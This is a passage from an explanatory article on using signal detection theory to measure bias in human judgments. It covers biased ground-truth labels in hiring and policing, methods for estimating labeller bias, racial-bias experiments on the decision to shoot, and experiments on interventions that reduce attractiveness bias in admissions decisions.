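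| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c | Implied threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 70% | 10% | 0.38 | 33% |
| Women, against the truth | 52% | 10% | 0.62 | 36% |
| Women, against the expert | 70% | 10% | 0.38 | 24% |

The recruiter's error rates for men and women are identical when measured against the expert's rulings. The implied threshold even suggests that the recruiter favours women, because the expert's rulings make capable women look rarer than they are.

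A fair recruiter would do worse on this test. Judged against the expert's rulings, a recruiter who accepted 70% of all capable women, including those with career breaks, would have a false-alarm rate of 14% and an implied threshold of 20% for women. The firm might then tell the recruiter to be stricter with women.

Medical researchers have studied the same effect in diagnostic tests. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example of a test that detects 80% of infections, judged against a reference test that detects only half of them but never raises a false alarm. The first test still appears to detect 80% if the two miss patients independently, but it appears to detect 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes a more cautious approach to COVID-19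 tests by finding the range of true error rates that the data allow. In a test of bias, such a range could easily be too wide to show which group the labeller favours, but it would accurately reflect the uncertainty.

### References that measure the wrong thing

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, distinguish between measuring the right thing badly for one group and measuring something else. Pulse oximeters do the first, missing dangerously low blood oxygen levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. An American algorithm did the second by using the cost of patients' care to represent their medical needs. Black patients had often received less care for the same illness, so the algorithm gave priority to healthier white patients.

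Arrest records can distort a test of bias in a similar way. Suppose 40% of defendants in each of two groups reoffend, and a judge predicts reoffending with a d' of 2 and a c of 0 for both. Police rearrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group, which lives in a heavily policed area, and 50% in the second. They never arrest an innocent person, and whether they catch a reoffender does not depend on the judge's prediction. If an analyst uses rearrest as the truth, every uncaught reoffender whom the judge correctly identified counts as a false alarm. The judge's false-alarm rate then appears to be 24% for the first group and 33% for the second, and the implied thresholds appear to be 27% and 14%, although both are really 40%. Because this makes the judge seem harsher on the lightly policed group, a judge who was somewhat harsher on the heavily policed group could pass the test.

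A different problem with using managers' ratings as the reference for hiring decisions is that the ratings may be racially biased. *Using machine bias to measure human bias* cites research in which supervisors gave Black employees lower performance ratings than white ones. If those ratings are unfair, a manager who underrates Black employees could make a recruiter with the same prejudice look accurate, as the expert does in the career-break example.

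The labeller may also have been trying to judge something other than what the reference measures. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that research on people working with predictive models has largely overlooked this problem. A recruiter looking for people who will stay for years will seem to make mistakes if the firm checks the decisions against first-year sales. If women sell less in their first year but stay longer, the recruiter might seem biased in favour of women. Li and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the data alone whether labels are biased, because that depends on what the labels were meant to measure.

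### Making the most of a few trusted labels

Good reference labels are expensive, and an organisation may have only a few hundred, often for cases that its labellers never saw. In *Using machine bias to measure human bias*, Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky train a separate machine-learning model on each labeller's past decisions, then use it to predict what that labeller would have decided in the cases with reference labels. They use the difference between the model's hit rates for men and women to estimate the same difference for the labeller.

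A model can add bias, for example by predicting too few yeses for women. To correct for this, the researchers adjust each model's cutoffs separately for each group until the number of predicted yeses is a fixed multiple of the number of real ones. They then divide the estimated gap by that multiple. They prove that this gives the labeller's true gap, and ranks labellers correctly, if the model has the right mathematical form and its prediction carries no further information about the truth once the labeller's decision is known. The second condition seems unlikely to hold for real people, because a model that smooths out a tired recruiter's lapses may well predict the truth better than the recruiter did.

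The researchers deliberately broke the assumption about mathematical form in their tests, which used simulated labellers and four public datasets. In one set, the labellers recognised about 95% of the truly positive men and between 54% and 90% of the truly positive women. With data on promotions, a prevalence of 20% and 100 trusted cases per group, the method's estimate of the gap was wrong by 8 percentage points on average. The average error was 16 points for comparing selection rates and 17 for training a model to predict the truth from the trusted cases. With 400 trusted cases per group, the three errors were 5, 16 and 14 points respectively. The method was less accurate on credit data, with an average error of 13 points with 100 trusted cases per group.

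A simpler alternative is to ask the labellers to judge the trusted cases. For labellers like the simulated ones, sampling error would make the estimated gap wrong by about 9 points on average with 100 cases per group and 4 points with 400. This is roughly as accurate as the models, so the models are mainly useful when the labellers have left or would behave differently in a test. With either method, an analyst would also need false-alarm rates to separate threshold from sensitivity.

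### Finding wrong labels without trusted ones

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, try to find wrong labels without any trusted ones. They train a separate model for each group on the suspect labels and use it to estimate each case's probability of a positive label. They flag a negative label if the case's probability is at least the average for the group's positively labelled cases, and a positive label if the probability is at most the average for the group's negatively labelled cases. They prove that the method finds every wrong label if the probabilities are ideal and fewer than half the labels of each kind are wrong in each group.

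In one simulation with 10,000 cases, 40% of the minority group's positive cases were wrongly labeled negative. The method found 82% of the wrong labels in that group, while an earlier method that ignored group membership found 22%. Li and colleagues also tried the method on real hate-speech labels, comparing ordinary yes-or-no labels with more expensive ones. Another team had built the more expensive labels from separate questions about eight aspects of each post, after removing inconsistent raters. The method did better than the alternatives for posts about every group they examined except men, where it came second on overall measures.

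However, it assumes that errors occur at random among a group's positive cases and at random among its negative cases. This assumption fails in the career-break example. If the expert rejects every woman with a career break, a model trained on the expert's labels will learn to reject them too, and will flag none of those rejections. The method is therefore better for choosing which labels to re-examine than for showing that the remaining ones are fair.

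### Fairness tests with biased labels

Biased reference labels can also mislead people trying to make a model fair. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, added a known bias to labels by setting the score threshold at 0.7 for Black people and 0.3 for white people. They trained models on those labels and applied six common measures of fairness. The measures generally detected the bias when the true prevalence was the same for both groups, but most barely changed when it differed, and none could distinguish bias from a real difference in prevalence.

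*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) studied the problem using real decisions from an audit study. Researchers had sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in the United States, varying the applicant's age while keeping skills and experience comparable. Employers called back 19% of the young applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones. Because the applicants were designed to be equally good on average, the gap is evidence of bias, even if we don't know which individuals deserved a call.

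Sariola and colleagues trained a model to predict callbacks, after removing some rejected older applicants from the training data so that both age groups had the same callback rate. The model's false-alarm rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for young applicants when measured against the employers' real decisions, so it seemed to favour older ones. They then estimated how much age had affected each application, and changed labels in the test data until the two groups' callback rates matched. When measured against these repaired labels, the false-alarm rate was 4.2 points higher for young applicants.

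This reversal is a good warning, but the repair moves callbacks from younger to older applicants, which tends to push the measured gap in that direction whichever applicants it picks. (The published algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, which does not match the paper's explanation and may be a misprint.) Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the applicants' true quality. An audit study can therefore show that employers treat equal applicants unequally, but it cannot supply the hit and false-alarm rates needed for signal detection theory.

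### Building a reference set

A good reference set starts with a written policy on what counts as a positive case. A hiring panel should decide whether "capable" means selling well in the first year or staying for three before it looks at any files. Breaking the question into parts, as the hate-speech researchers did, makes experts less likely to answer from a general impression of the person.

The experts should not see the labeller's decision, because they may defer to it and repeat its mistakes. Hiding the person's group also helps where group membership is irrelevant, although essays and career histories often reveal it. In content review, hiding the group could do harm, since an expert may need to know who is speaking to recognise a joke between friends.

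If three experts are each wrong 5% of the time, independently, their majority view is wrong only 0.7% of the time. At 10% prevalence, using that majority view would reduce the false c in the first example from 0.34 to 0.08. But a majority vote can't correct a bias that all three share, such as distrust of career breaks. For this reason, Dong and colleagues reject the majority view of the labellers as a reference and suggest using senior recruiters with plenty of time instead. It would also make sense to choose experts with different backgrounds and check whether they disagree more about one group than another.

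The sample must include cases the labellers accepted and cases they rejected, from every group. A platform that reviews only the posts it removed will find wrongful removals but no misses, so it cannot calculate a hit rate. Police records have the same gap, because officers learn nothing about the drivers they let go. Random sampling is simple, but it takes many expert reviews when positive cases are rare, about 1,000 to find 100 positives at 10% prevalence. Reviewing a larger share of the posts that labellers flagged requires fewer reviews, provided that the analyst weights the results to match the original mix.

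## Laboratory experiments on the decision to shoot

Experts cannot bias the ground truth if the experimenter fixes the right answers before anyone judges the cases. Psychologists have used this approach to study whether people need less evidence to shoot a Black man than a white one. The question arose from the death of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed immigrant from West Africa. In February 1999, four plain-clothes officers in New York ordered him not to move. He reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots and killed him. Nobody can tell from one case whether the officers would have waited longer before shooting a white man, but an experiment can repeat the decision many times with armed and unarmed men of both races.

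### A game with known answers

For *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), Correll, Park and colleagues built a video game from photographs of 20 young men, ten Black and ten white. Each man appeared four times, twice with a gun and twice with a harmless object such as a wallet or a phone. Players watched a series of empty scenes, such as parks and train stations, until a man appeared in one. They had to press "shoot" if he was armed and "don't shoot" if he was not, usually within 850 milliseconds. Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for not shooting an armed one.

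The game suits signal detection theory because players make both kinds of error and we know for certain which men are armed. Half the men of each race are armed, so players have no statistical reason to treat the races differently. If d' is also the same for both races, the two tests for bias, comparing criteria and comparing implied thresholds, must agree. The points also determine the best threshold. A correct decision rather than a wrong one is worth 50 points when the man is armed and 25 when he is unarmed, so the cost ratio k is 2 and players should shoot anyone who is at least 33% likely to be armed.

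The clearest results came from 39 students, nearly all of them white, who played with a 630-millisecond limit and earned money for their points. They failed to shoot about 12% of the armed white men and 7% of the armed Black men. They shot about 12% of the unarmed white men and 16% of the unarmed Black men. Average d' was almost identical, at 2.47 for white men and 2.48 for Black men, but average c was 0.03 for white men and -0.24 for Black men. These averages imply thresholds of roughly 52% for white men and 36% for Black men.

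The students' threshold for Black men was close to the 33% that would have earned the most points, but their threshold for white men was far too high, so by the game's scoring their main mistake was being too reluctant to shoot white men. This is still bias, because the scoring was the same for Black and white men, and the students shot unarmed Black men over a third more often than unarmed white men.

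With the longer limit, students made few errors, and the gap in c fell from 0.27 to less than 0.10. Race mostly affected their speed. In one experiment, they shot armed Black men 10 milliseconds faster than armed white men, and took 11 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

A weakness of these experiments is the small number of photographs. More than 90% of the players in the faster game shot one of the unarmed Black men, and another target had a stripe on his shorts that looked like a gun. Correll and colleagues removed six such pictures from the main analysis. When they included these pictures, the difference in c remained, but the difference in mistaken shootings was no longer significant.

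The bias did not seem to require hostility. Students who thought American culture stereotypes Black people as violent showed more bias in their response times, but students who scored higher on measures of prejudice did not. In another experiment, 25 Black and 21 white adults from Denver showed similar amounts of bias in their response times.

### Police officers and the public

Police officers practise this kind of decision, so they might behave differently from students. In *Across the Thin Blue Line*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2007) tested 124 officers from Denver, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and 127 Denver residents recruited at motor-vehicle offices. They then repeated the experiment with the shorter limit on 31 more officers and 45 more residents. The implied thresholds below are approximate because they come from each group's average c and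 d'.

| Group and time limit | d' for Black men | d' for white men | c for Black men | c for white men | Implied threshold, Black men | Implied threshold, white men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers from 14 states, 850 ms | 3.42 | 3.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 51% | 51% |
| Denver officers, 850 ms | 3.54 | 3.50 | -0.03 | 0.01 | 47% | 51% |
| Denver residents, 850 ms | 3.12 | 3.24 | -0.09 | -0.03 | 43% | 48% |
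| Denver officers, 630 ms | 2.39 | 2.17 | -0.07 | -0.12 | 46% | 43% |
| Denver residents, 630 ms | 1.39 | 1.47 | -0.30 | -0.18 | 40% | 43% |

Officers were better than residents at telling guns from other objects, especially when they had to hurry. Residents had a significantly lower criterion for Black men in both versions of the game, but officers did not. Correll and colleagues concluded that police do not show bias in their final decisions.

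The numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the slower game, the Denver officers' gap in c was 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.04, so their true gap could easily have been as large as the residents' 0.06. A direct test found no significant difference between the three groups' gaps (p = .16). Errors were also rare. If everyone had made them at the average rate, about 30% of the individual hit and false-alarm rates would have been perfect and needed a correction. The faster game produced more errors and a clearer contrast between officers and residents, though with only 31 officers it narrowly missed significance (p = .059).

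Officers were no less biased than residents in how quickly they responded. Both groups took longer to hold fire on unarmed Black men than on unarmed white men, and longer to shoot armed white men than armed Black men. These two delays add up to 21 milliseconds for the officers from 14 states, 28 for the Denver officers and 24 for the residents. Officers from larger cities, and from districts with more violent crime or more Black residents, showed more of this bias in speed but no more bias in their criteria.

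Practice may explain the pattern. Correll and colleagues had 58 students play the slower game twice on each of two days. On both days, the students had a lower criterion for Black men in the first round but not in the second, while the bias in their response times did not change. The improvement had disappeared by the start of the second day, which is discouraging for training. Experience can also have the opposite effect. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) cites a 2013 study by Sim, Correll and Sadler in which officers who regularly dealt with gang crime involving minorities did show bias in their decisions.

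*Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (Mekawi and Bresin, 2015) combined 42 laboratory studies and examined five measures of bias. According to Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*, it found that people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets, slower to hold fire on unarmed Black targets, and more likely to use a lenient threshold for shooting Black targets. The bias in the original experiments was therefore not a chance result from one laboratory, although an average criterion across studies is hard to interpret because the racial gap in the criterion depends so much on the time limit.

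*Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025), by Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, reports a later and much larger experiment, in which 659 Milwaukee police officers used realistic handguns to respond to video scenarios. In some versions of a scenario, such as a traffic stop, the suspect complied, and in others he did not. Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not antagonistic. In those encounters the risk was about 1.5 times as high for Black suspects, according to *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical review on the Replication Index blog. The 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0, so the true risk could be nearly equal for the two groups or about twice as high for Black suspects.

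### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory treats a decision as one look at the evidence and does not use response times. This is a serious limitation when a longer time limit causes most of the bias to appear in response times instead of errors. The diffusion model treats the decision as a rapid series of noisy looks. A running total of the evidence starts between two boundaries, one for "shoot" and one for "don't shoot", and the person responds when the total reaches either one.

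The average evidence gained per second is the drift, v, which is positive if the evidence favours shooting and negative if it favours holding fire. The distance between the boundaries, a, measures caution, since a wider gap makes decisions slower and more accurate. The starting point, s, is the position of the total at the outset, as a share of the distance from the "don't shoot" boundary to the "shoot" boundary. A starting point above one half means the person leans towards shooting before looking at the object. The model also allows a fixed time for seeing the picture and pressing the button. If the noise in the evidence is the unit of measurement,

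probability of shooting = (1 - exp(-2vsa)) / (1 - exp(-2va))

When the starting point is halfway, this simplifies to 1/(1 + exp(-va)).

Suppose the boundaries are 1 apart, and for white men a player starts halfway between them, with a drift of 2 for guns and -2 for harmless objects. A player biased against Black men could start at 0.55 for them, or could start halfway but have a drift of 2.26 for guns and -1.74 for harmless objects. The table gives average decision times in milliseconds, excluding the fixed time.

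| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Time to shoot correctly | Time to hold fire correctly | Time to shoot by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 88% | 12% | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| Black men, starting lean | 91% | 15% | 175 | 205 | 175 |
| Black men, different evidence | 91% | 15% | 179 | 202 | 202 |

Signal detection theory cannot distinguish the two biases. In both cases c is -0.14 for Black men and 0 for white men, and d' hardly differs between the races. The times of correct decisions do not help much either. The biases differ in the speed of mistaken shootings, which are fast if the player starts close to the "shoot" boundary and slow if misleading evidence gradually moves the player there.

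The model also explains why bias appears more in errors under a short time limit and more in response times under a longer one. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* estimated that students set the boundaries about 1.0 apart when the limit was 630 milliseconds and 1.36 apart when it was 850. For the player whose evidence differs by race, widening the boundaries from 1 to 1.36 would reduce the racial gap in false-alarm rates from 3.0 to 2.4 percentage points, but would more than double the extra time needed to hold fire on unarmed Black men, to 26 milliseconds.

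### A starting lean or different evidence

*How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* applied the diffusion model to four sets of white students, 318 in all. In the first set, a signal detection analysis showed no sign of a lower criterion for Black men; if anything, the criterion was higher. Yet those students were clearly faster to shoot armed Black men and slower to hold fire on unarmed ones. The diffusion model explained this by a difference in drift, with a gun providing stronger evidence for shooting when a Black man held it.

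Across all four sets, race had almost no effect on the starting point, so the students do not seem to have leaned towards shooting Black men before they looked at the object. The drift towards shooting was 0.25 standard deviations higher for armed Black men than for armed white men. The students also set their boundaries slightly further apart for Black men, perhaps because they were trying to avoid a biased mistake.

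The evidence for the effect on drift is mixed. The difference appeared for guns in the first two experiments, for harmless objects in the third, and for both in the fourth. In the combined analysis, the 95% interval for guns barely excluded zero, and the interval for harmless objects included it. *Examining Racial Bias in Evidence Accumulation* (Carrillo, 2024) found no significant effect of race on evidence accumulation in two further studies.

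One experiment gives a more direct reason to distrust the usual reading of c. When researchers blurred the objects in half the pictures, students missed more guns (13% instead of 9%) but shot fewer unarmed men (10% instead of 12%). The signal detection analysis showed a stricter criterion and no clear change in d', even though the researchers had changed only the pictures. A gap in c between Black and white men could likewise come from what players see.

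The diffusion model narrows the possible explanations but still allows two. Players may treat a man's race as part of the evidence, or they may see the same object and apply a lower standard when deciding whether each glimpse of it counts towards shooting. Both would change the drift, and *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish between them. The old ambiguity between a shift in perception and a shift in threshold therefore remains, but the likely remedy changes. If race affects the drift, telling people to slow down will reduce their errors but leave the bias in place, so training them to concentrate on the object might work better.

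Researchers have not agreed on which part of the model race affects in police officers. Johnson and colleagues found that race did not affect officers' drift, but their starting point was closer to shooting for Black men. The officers set their boundaries further apart than students did, and this caution kept the small shift in starting point from causing a significant racial difference in their decisions. In the Milwaukee simulator, Pleskac and colleagues found that race affected drift but not the starting point.

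*Comparing One-Boundary and Two-Boundary Evidence Accumulation Models for Go/No-Go Processes* analyzed police training data and concluded that officers needed less accumulated evidence to shoot Black suspects, which is close to the original idea of a lower threshold. In a real encounter, an officer who doesn't shoot keeps watching rather than pressing "don't shoot", so a model with only a "shoot" boundary may fit better. The study's simulations also showed that using the wrong version of the model can hide real effects or produce false ones. At least for police, it is too early to say that the diffusion model has replaced a lower criterion with a difference in evidence.

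### From the game to real shootings

Critics of the game question whether it reveals much about police shootings, partly because half the men in it are armed. Guns are much rarer in most police encounters, and people's criteria ought to depend on how rare they are. If only 5% of the men had guns and the 39 students kept the same criteria, they would shoot white men who had about a 5% chance of being armed and Black men who had about a 3% chance. People who knew that guns were rare would presumably become stricter about shooting, and the racial gap could change when they did. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias*, a thesis that varied the share of armed men, found that false alarms generally fell as guns became rarer, but that racial bias in how quickly and how often players shot armed men generally grew.

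The game also leaves out what officers know before they arrive. Johnson and colleagues estimated from the Guardian's database of police shootings that dispatchers gave officers information in 64% of cases, including the suspect's race in 29% and whether he was armed in 55%. They added dispatch messages to the game. Without a message, students shot 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed white men. When a message gave the man's race, with or without a warning that he was armed, the students showed no racial bias in their errors. The officers' starting lean also disappeared.

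Johnson and colleagues suggest that knowing a man's race in advance gives people time to control their stereotypes. The messages may also have alerted players to the purpose of the experiment, which would not happen on patrol. A warning that the man was armed moved the starting point away from shooting, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers checked their measure by changing the game's payoffs and concluded that it was sound, but the result makes it harder to interpret the starting point as a simple readiness to shoot.

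Defenders of the experiments can reply that in records of real shootings, a suspect's race is confounded with the neighbourhood, the reason for the call and the suspect's behaviour, some of which may not have been recorded. Correll and colleagues therefore presented their work as a supplement to field research. Experimenters can control the neighbourhood, for example, although the results so far are inconsistent. An earlier study found that racial bias disappeared when the men stood in front of dangerous-looking scenes, but in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* the effect of the scenes differed between experiments.

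The Milwaukee simulator study addresses several objections at once, since it tested trained officers with realistic weapons and suspects who behaved in different ways. Its results conflict with both the view that training removes bias and the view that officers are biased in every encounter. Replication Index points out that the data date from 2017 and that in 2019 some of the same researchers published an article, since retracted, that reported no evidence of anti-Black disparities in fatal police shootings. It criticises them for not mentioning the simulator data then and for not discussing the conflict in 2025. The criticism about disclosure is fair, but both results could be true. A simulator gives every officer the same encounters with Black and white suspects, while a count of real shootings also depends on whom the police meet and how those encounters begin.

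## Laboratory experiments on admissions and pay decisions

Players in the shooting game have less than a second to identify one object. Recruiters and admissions readers usually have longer, but they must combine several facts, such as grades, references and an interview, none of them decisive alone. Psychologists have built slower tasks that imitate these decisions. The experimenter again sets the right answers, so researchers can measure d' and c for each group of applicants and see what changes them.

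### The Judgment Bias Task

Axt, Nguyen and Nosek introduced the Judgment Bias Task in 2018. Participants decide which of 64 invented students to admit to an academic honour society. Each application gives average grades in science and in the humanities, a rating of the recommendation letters and an interview score. Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) explain the scoring in *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*. Both grade averages run from 1 to 4, letters are rated from 1 (bad) to 4 (excellent), and the interview score is divided by 25 to put it on the same scale. The four numbers add up to 14 for half the applicants, who should be admitted, and to 13 for the other half, who should be rejected. For example, a student with 3.8 in science, 3.3 in humanities, good letters (3) and an interview score of 97.5 (3.9) has a total of 14, as does one with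 3.1 in science, 3.4 in humanities, excellent letters (4) and an interview score of 87.5 (3.5).

Participants first see every application for one second, then go through them again and accept about half. They know that the four facts count equally, but they aren't shown the totals. Each application also includes an irrelevant detail, usually a photograph that other people had rated for attractiveness, and sometimes a political party's logo. The experimenters rotate the photographs, so each application is as likely to appear with an attractive face as with an unattractive one. Prevalence is therefore 50% in both groups, as in the shooting game, so the two tests for bias agree whenever d' is the same in both groups.

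Axt and Lai, in *Reducing Discrimination* (2019), report typical results. Among 431 people who saw photographs, average c was -0.13 for more attractive applicants and -0.01 for less attractive ones. With a d' of about 1, this means accepting more attractive applicants if they had at least a 47% chance of being in the stronger half, and less attractive ones if they had at least a 50% chance. Among 320 Democrats and Republicans who saw party logos, c was -0.15 for applicants from their own party and -0.01 for those from the other. In later control groups, the difference in c between more and less attractive applicants ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. The bias is small but has been consistent, and it appears in people who say they don't want it. In one control group, 89% said they did not want to use attractiveness in their decisions.

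The task measures a group's average bias better than any one person's. Each participant judges only 16 applicants of each kind, such as strong and attractive. If the decisions are independent and d' is 1, sampling error alone would give one person's gap in c a standard deviation of about 0.33. Roy and colleagues observed standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.41 in two control groups. Around 60% of the variance between people would therefore be noise, which implies a reliability of only about 0.4. This estimate is rough, but a firm would be unwise to use one sitting to decide which of its recruiters are biased. Low reliability may also help explain why the gap correlates at only about 0.1 with people's stated preference for attractive people.

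### Fewer errors or more even ones

Axt and Lai argue that an organisation can reduce discrimination by making fewer mistakes or by spreading its mistakes more evenly. They illustrate this with an invented technology company that has 50 male and 50 female applicants for 50 internships. Each sex has 25 stronger and 25 weaker candidates, and the company judges 60% of each sex correctly, which leaves 20 mistakes per sex. Among men, it hires 15 weaker candidates and rejects 5 stronger ones, while among women it hires 5 weaker candidates and rejects 15 stronger ones.

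The company therefore hires 80% of the stronger men and 60% of the weaker ones, but 40% of the stronger women and 20% of the weaker ones. These rates give a d' of 0.59 for both sexes, with a c of -0.55 for men and 0.55 for women. The company is equally poor at judging men and women, and it demands far more evidence from women. It hires 35 men and 15 women. (The table of hires printed in the paper doesn't add up to 25 stronger and 25 weaker applicants of each sex, so these figures come from the error rates in its text.)

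One remedy raises accuracy to 92%, but three quarters of the mistakes about men still favour them and three quarters of the mistakes about women still harm them. The other leaves accuracy at 60% but lowers both shares to 55%.

| | Stronger men hired | Weaker men hired | Stronger women hired | Weaker women hired | d' | c for men | c for women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.59 | -0.55 | 0.55 |
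| Fewer mistakes | 24 | 3 | 22 | 1 | 2.93 | -0.29 | 0.29 |
| More even mistakes | 16 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 0.51 | -0.10 | 0.10 |

Both remedies leave the company with 27 men and 23 women. Under the first, 8 mistakes remain and 3 stronger women lose out, while under the second, 40 mistakes remain and 11 stronger women lose out. Anyone who looked only at the sex ratio of the new interns would think the two remedies equally good.

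Axt and Lai measure bias in their experiments by the gap in c, which falls by almost half under the first remedy in this example. Yet they describe that remedy as leaving bias unchanged, because the same share of mistakes favours men. If the company had kept its two criteria while d' rose to 2.93, it would have hired about 29 men and 21 women, and 89% of its remaining mistakes about men would have favoured them. An auditor who tracked the share of mistakes favouring men would conclude that bias had grown, when the company had only become better at judging applicants.

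### Time, effort and warnings

Axt and Lai ran eight experiments with 7,921 volunteers from Project Implicit, a website for research on attitudes. Seven of the experiments used the Judgment Bias Task. The table gives average d' and the gap in c between the less favoured and the more favoured group, without and with each change.

| Change | d' without | d' with | Gap in c without | Gap in c with |
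| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide the photographs | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Hide the party logos | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.14 | – |
| Allow only 1.8 seconds | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Allow only 1.5 seconds | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Force a wait of 4.5 seconds | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Advise trusting one's instincts | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Advise thinking hard | 1.01 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
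| Warn about attractiveness | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Warn, and force a wait | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Hiding the photographs or logos made favouritism impossible and also made people slightly more accurate. Irrelevant information apparently reduces accuracy even apart from causing favouritism, perhaps by drawing attention away from the grades. This is a modest argument for hiding group membership from labellers where the job allows it.

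Changes in time and effort affected sensitivity, but none had a significant effect on the gap in c, although the gap looks smaller with the forced wait. Warning people that decision-makers tend to go easier on attractive applicants, and asking them to avoid this, almost closed the gap but did not reliably improve sensitivity. In an earlier experiment, people given the same warning became stricter with attractive applicants and more lenient with unattractive ones, whatever their grades. Combining the warning with a forced wait improved sensitivity and reduced the gap.

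The remaining experiment used the shooting game with limits of 630, 710 and 790 milliseconds. Average d' rose from 1.21 at the shortest limit to 1.96 at the longest. The racial gap in c fell from 0.11 to 0.06, but the change was not significant. Students in Correll and colleagues' study had shown a much larger drop with a longer limit. The difference is hard to interpret because Axt and Lai excluded half the people in the fastest condition for responding too rarely or too inaccurately. When they included everyone, the racial bias was much weaker overall.

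They conclude that time pressure increases discrimination because the same bias affects more errors. This is true of the averages, but the effect is tiny. In the experiment with the 1.8-second limit, the criteria and sensitivities imply that the gap in acceptance rates between attractive and unattractive applicants rose from about 6.0 to 6.4 percentage points. Each participant also made about four more mistakes, which hurt strong applicants whether or not they were attractive. Giving recruiters more time would probably do little to reduce favouritism.

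The warning looks more promising as a way to reduce favouritism, though people received it immediately before a task lasting a few minutes. It also concerned attractiveness, which few people feel strongly about. A recruiter might dismiss a similar warning about race, or overreact to it. Axt and Lai add that in earlier experiments such warnings helped only when they named the attribute, and telling people that applicants would differ on "irrelevant characteristics" did not work.

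### How a photograph enters the decision

The way people reach their decisions can change even when the gap in c does not. Axt and Johnson (2021), in *Understanding mechanisms behind discrimination using diffusion decision modeling*, applied the diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary, to three of the earlier experiments and a new one, with about 4,700 participants in all.

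Attractiveness acted mainly as evidence. In the first analysis, strong applicants produced an average drift of 0.31 towards acceptance and weak ones a drift of -0.22, a difference of 0.54 before rounding. Attractive applicants had a drift 0.05 higher than unattractive ones, so an attractive photograph counted for about a tenth as much as being in the stronger half of the applicants. People also started slightly closer to accepting attractive applicants (0.493 of the way between the boundaries, compared with 0.483).

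Warning people reduced the effect of attractiveness on drift in both analyses. Telling them to think hard moved the boundaries further apart, so they gathered more evidence before deciding. The 1.8-second limit nearly halved the distance between the boundaries and made people rely more on attractiveness while they gathered evidence. These two effects roughly cancelled out because the photograph had less time to influence the decision. The signal detection analysis had correctly shown no change in the bias of the decisions, but this result was misleading about how people made them.

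The model does not explain why attractiveness counts as evidence. Participants may treat attractiveness as a qualification in itself, or an attractive face may make the same grades seem more impressive. This resembles the ambiguity between a shift in threshold and a shift in perception, and response times again do not resolve it. The estimates for individuals are also unreliable because each person judged so few applicants of each kind. The model predicted that mistakes would be faster than they were.

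### A contest between thirty interventions

The warning works on only one attribute at a time, but a real applicant has a face, an accent, an age and a surname. To find more general remedies, Roy and colleagues held a contest in which researchers from around the world submitted 30 interventions to test on the Judgment Bias Task. Each intervention could take no more than seven minutes and could not alter the task or mention attractiveness.

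In the first round, with 11,196 volunteers after exclusions, nine interventions significantly raised sensitivity, narrowed the gap in c, or both. With 30 interventions and two measures, about three apparent successes could have come from chance. The second round therefore retested these nine and two others on paid participants, including 4,446 in the main experiment. Four of the nine, including a seven-minute mindfulness recording and a story with an attractive villain, had no reliable effect the second time. The table shows the second-round results for the six interventions that reliably raised d' or narrowed the gap in c.

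| Intervention | Accuracy | d' | Gap in c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Accept anyone who meets two of three set standards | 80% | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Accept anyone above the pool's overall average | 74% | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| Practise on 32 applicants with feedback | 69% | 1.11 | 0.08 |
| Estimate the averages and write one's own rule | 67% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Apply set cutoffs, mainly for science and interviews | 65% | 0.79 | 0.00 |
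| Write a rule based on one qualification | 65% | 0.85 | 0.06 |

The first two improved both measures. Practice with feedback reliably improved only sensitivity, and writing one's own rule reduced only the gap in c. Roy and colleagues dropped the last two because they made decisions fairer between the groups but increased the total number of wrong decisions.

Most of the interventions that had no reliable effect tried to change how participants thought about people. One showed film clips of attractive characters killing civilians, another described how orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, and another told participants that they would have to justify a decision afterwards. The interventions that helped usually gave participants a definite procedure for using the grades, letters and interview scores. However, one such procedure, which asked people to set their own minimum for each qualification,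 made no reliable difference.

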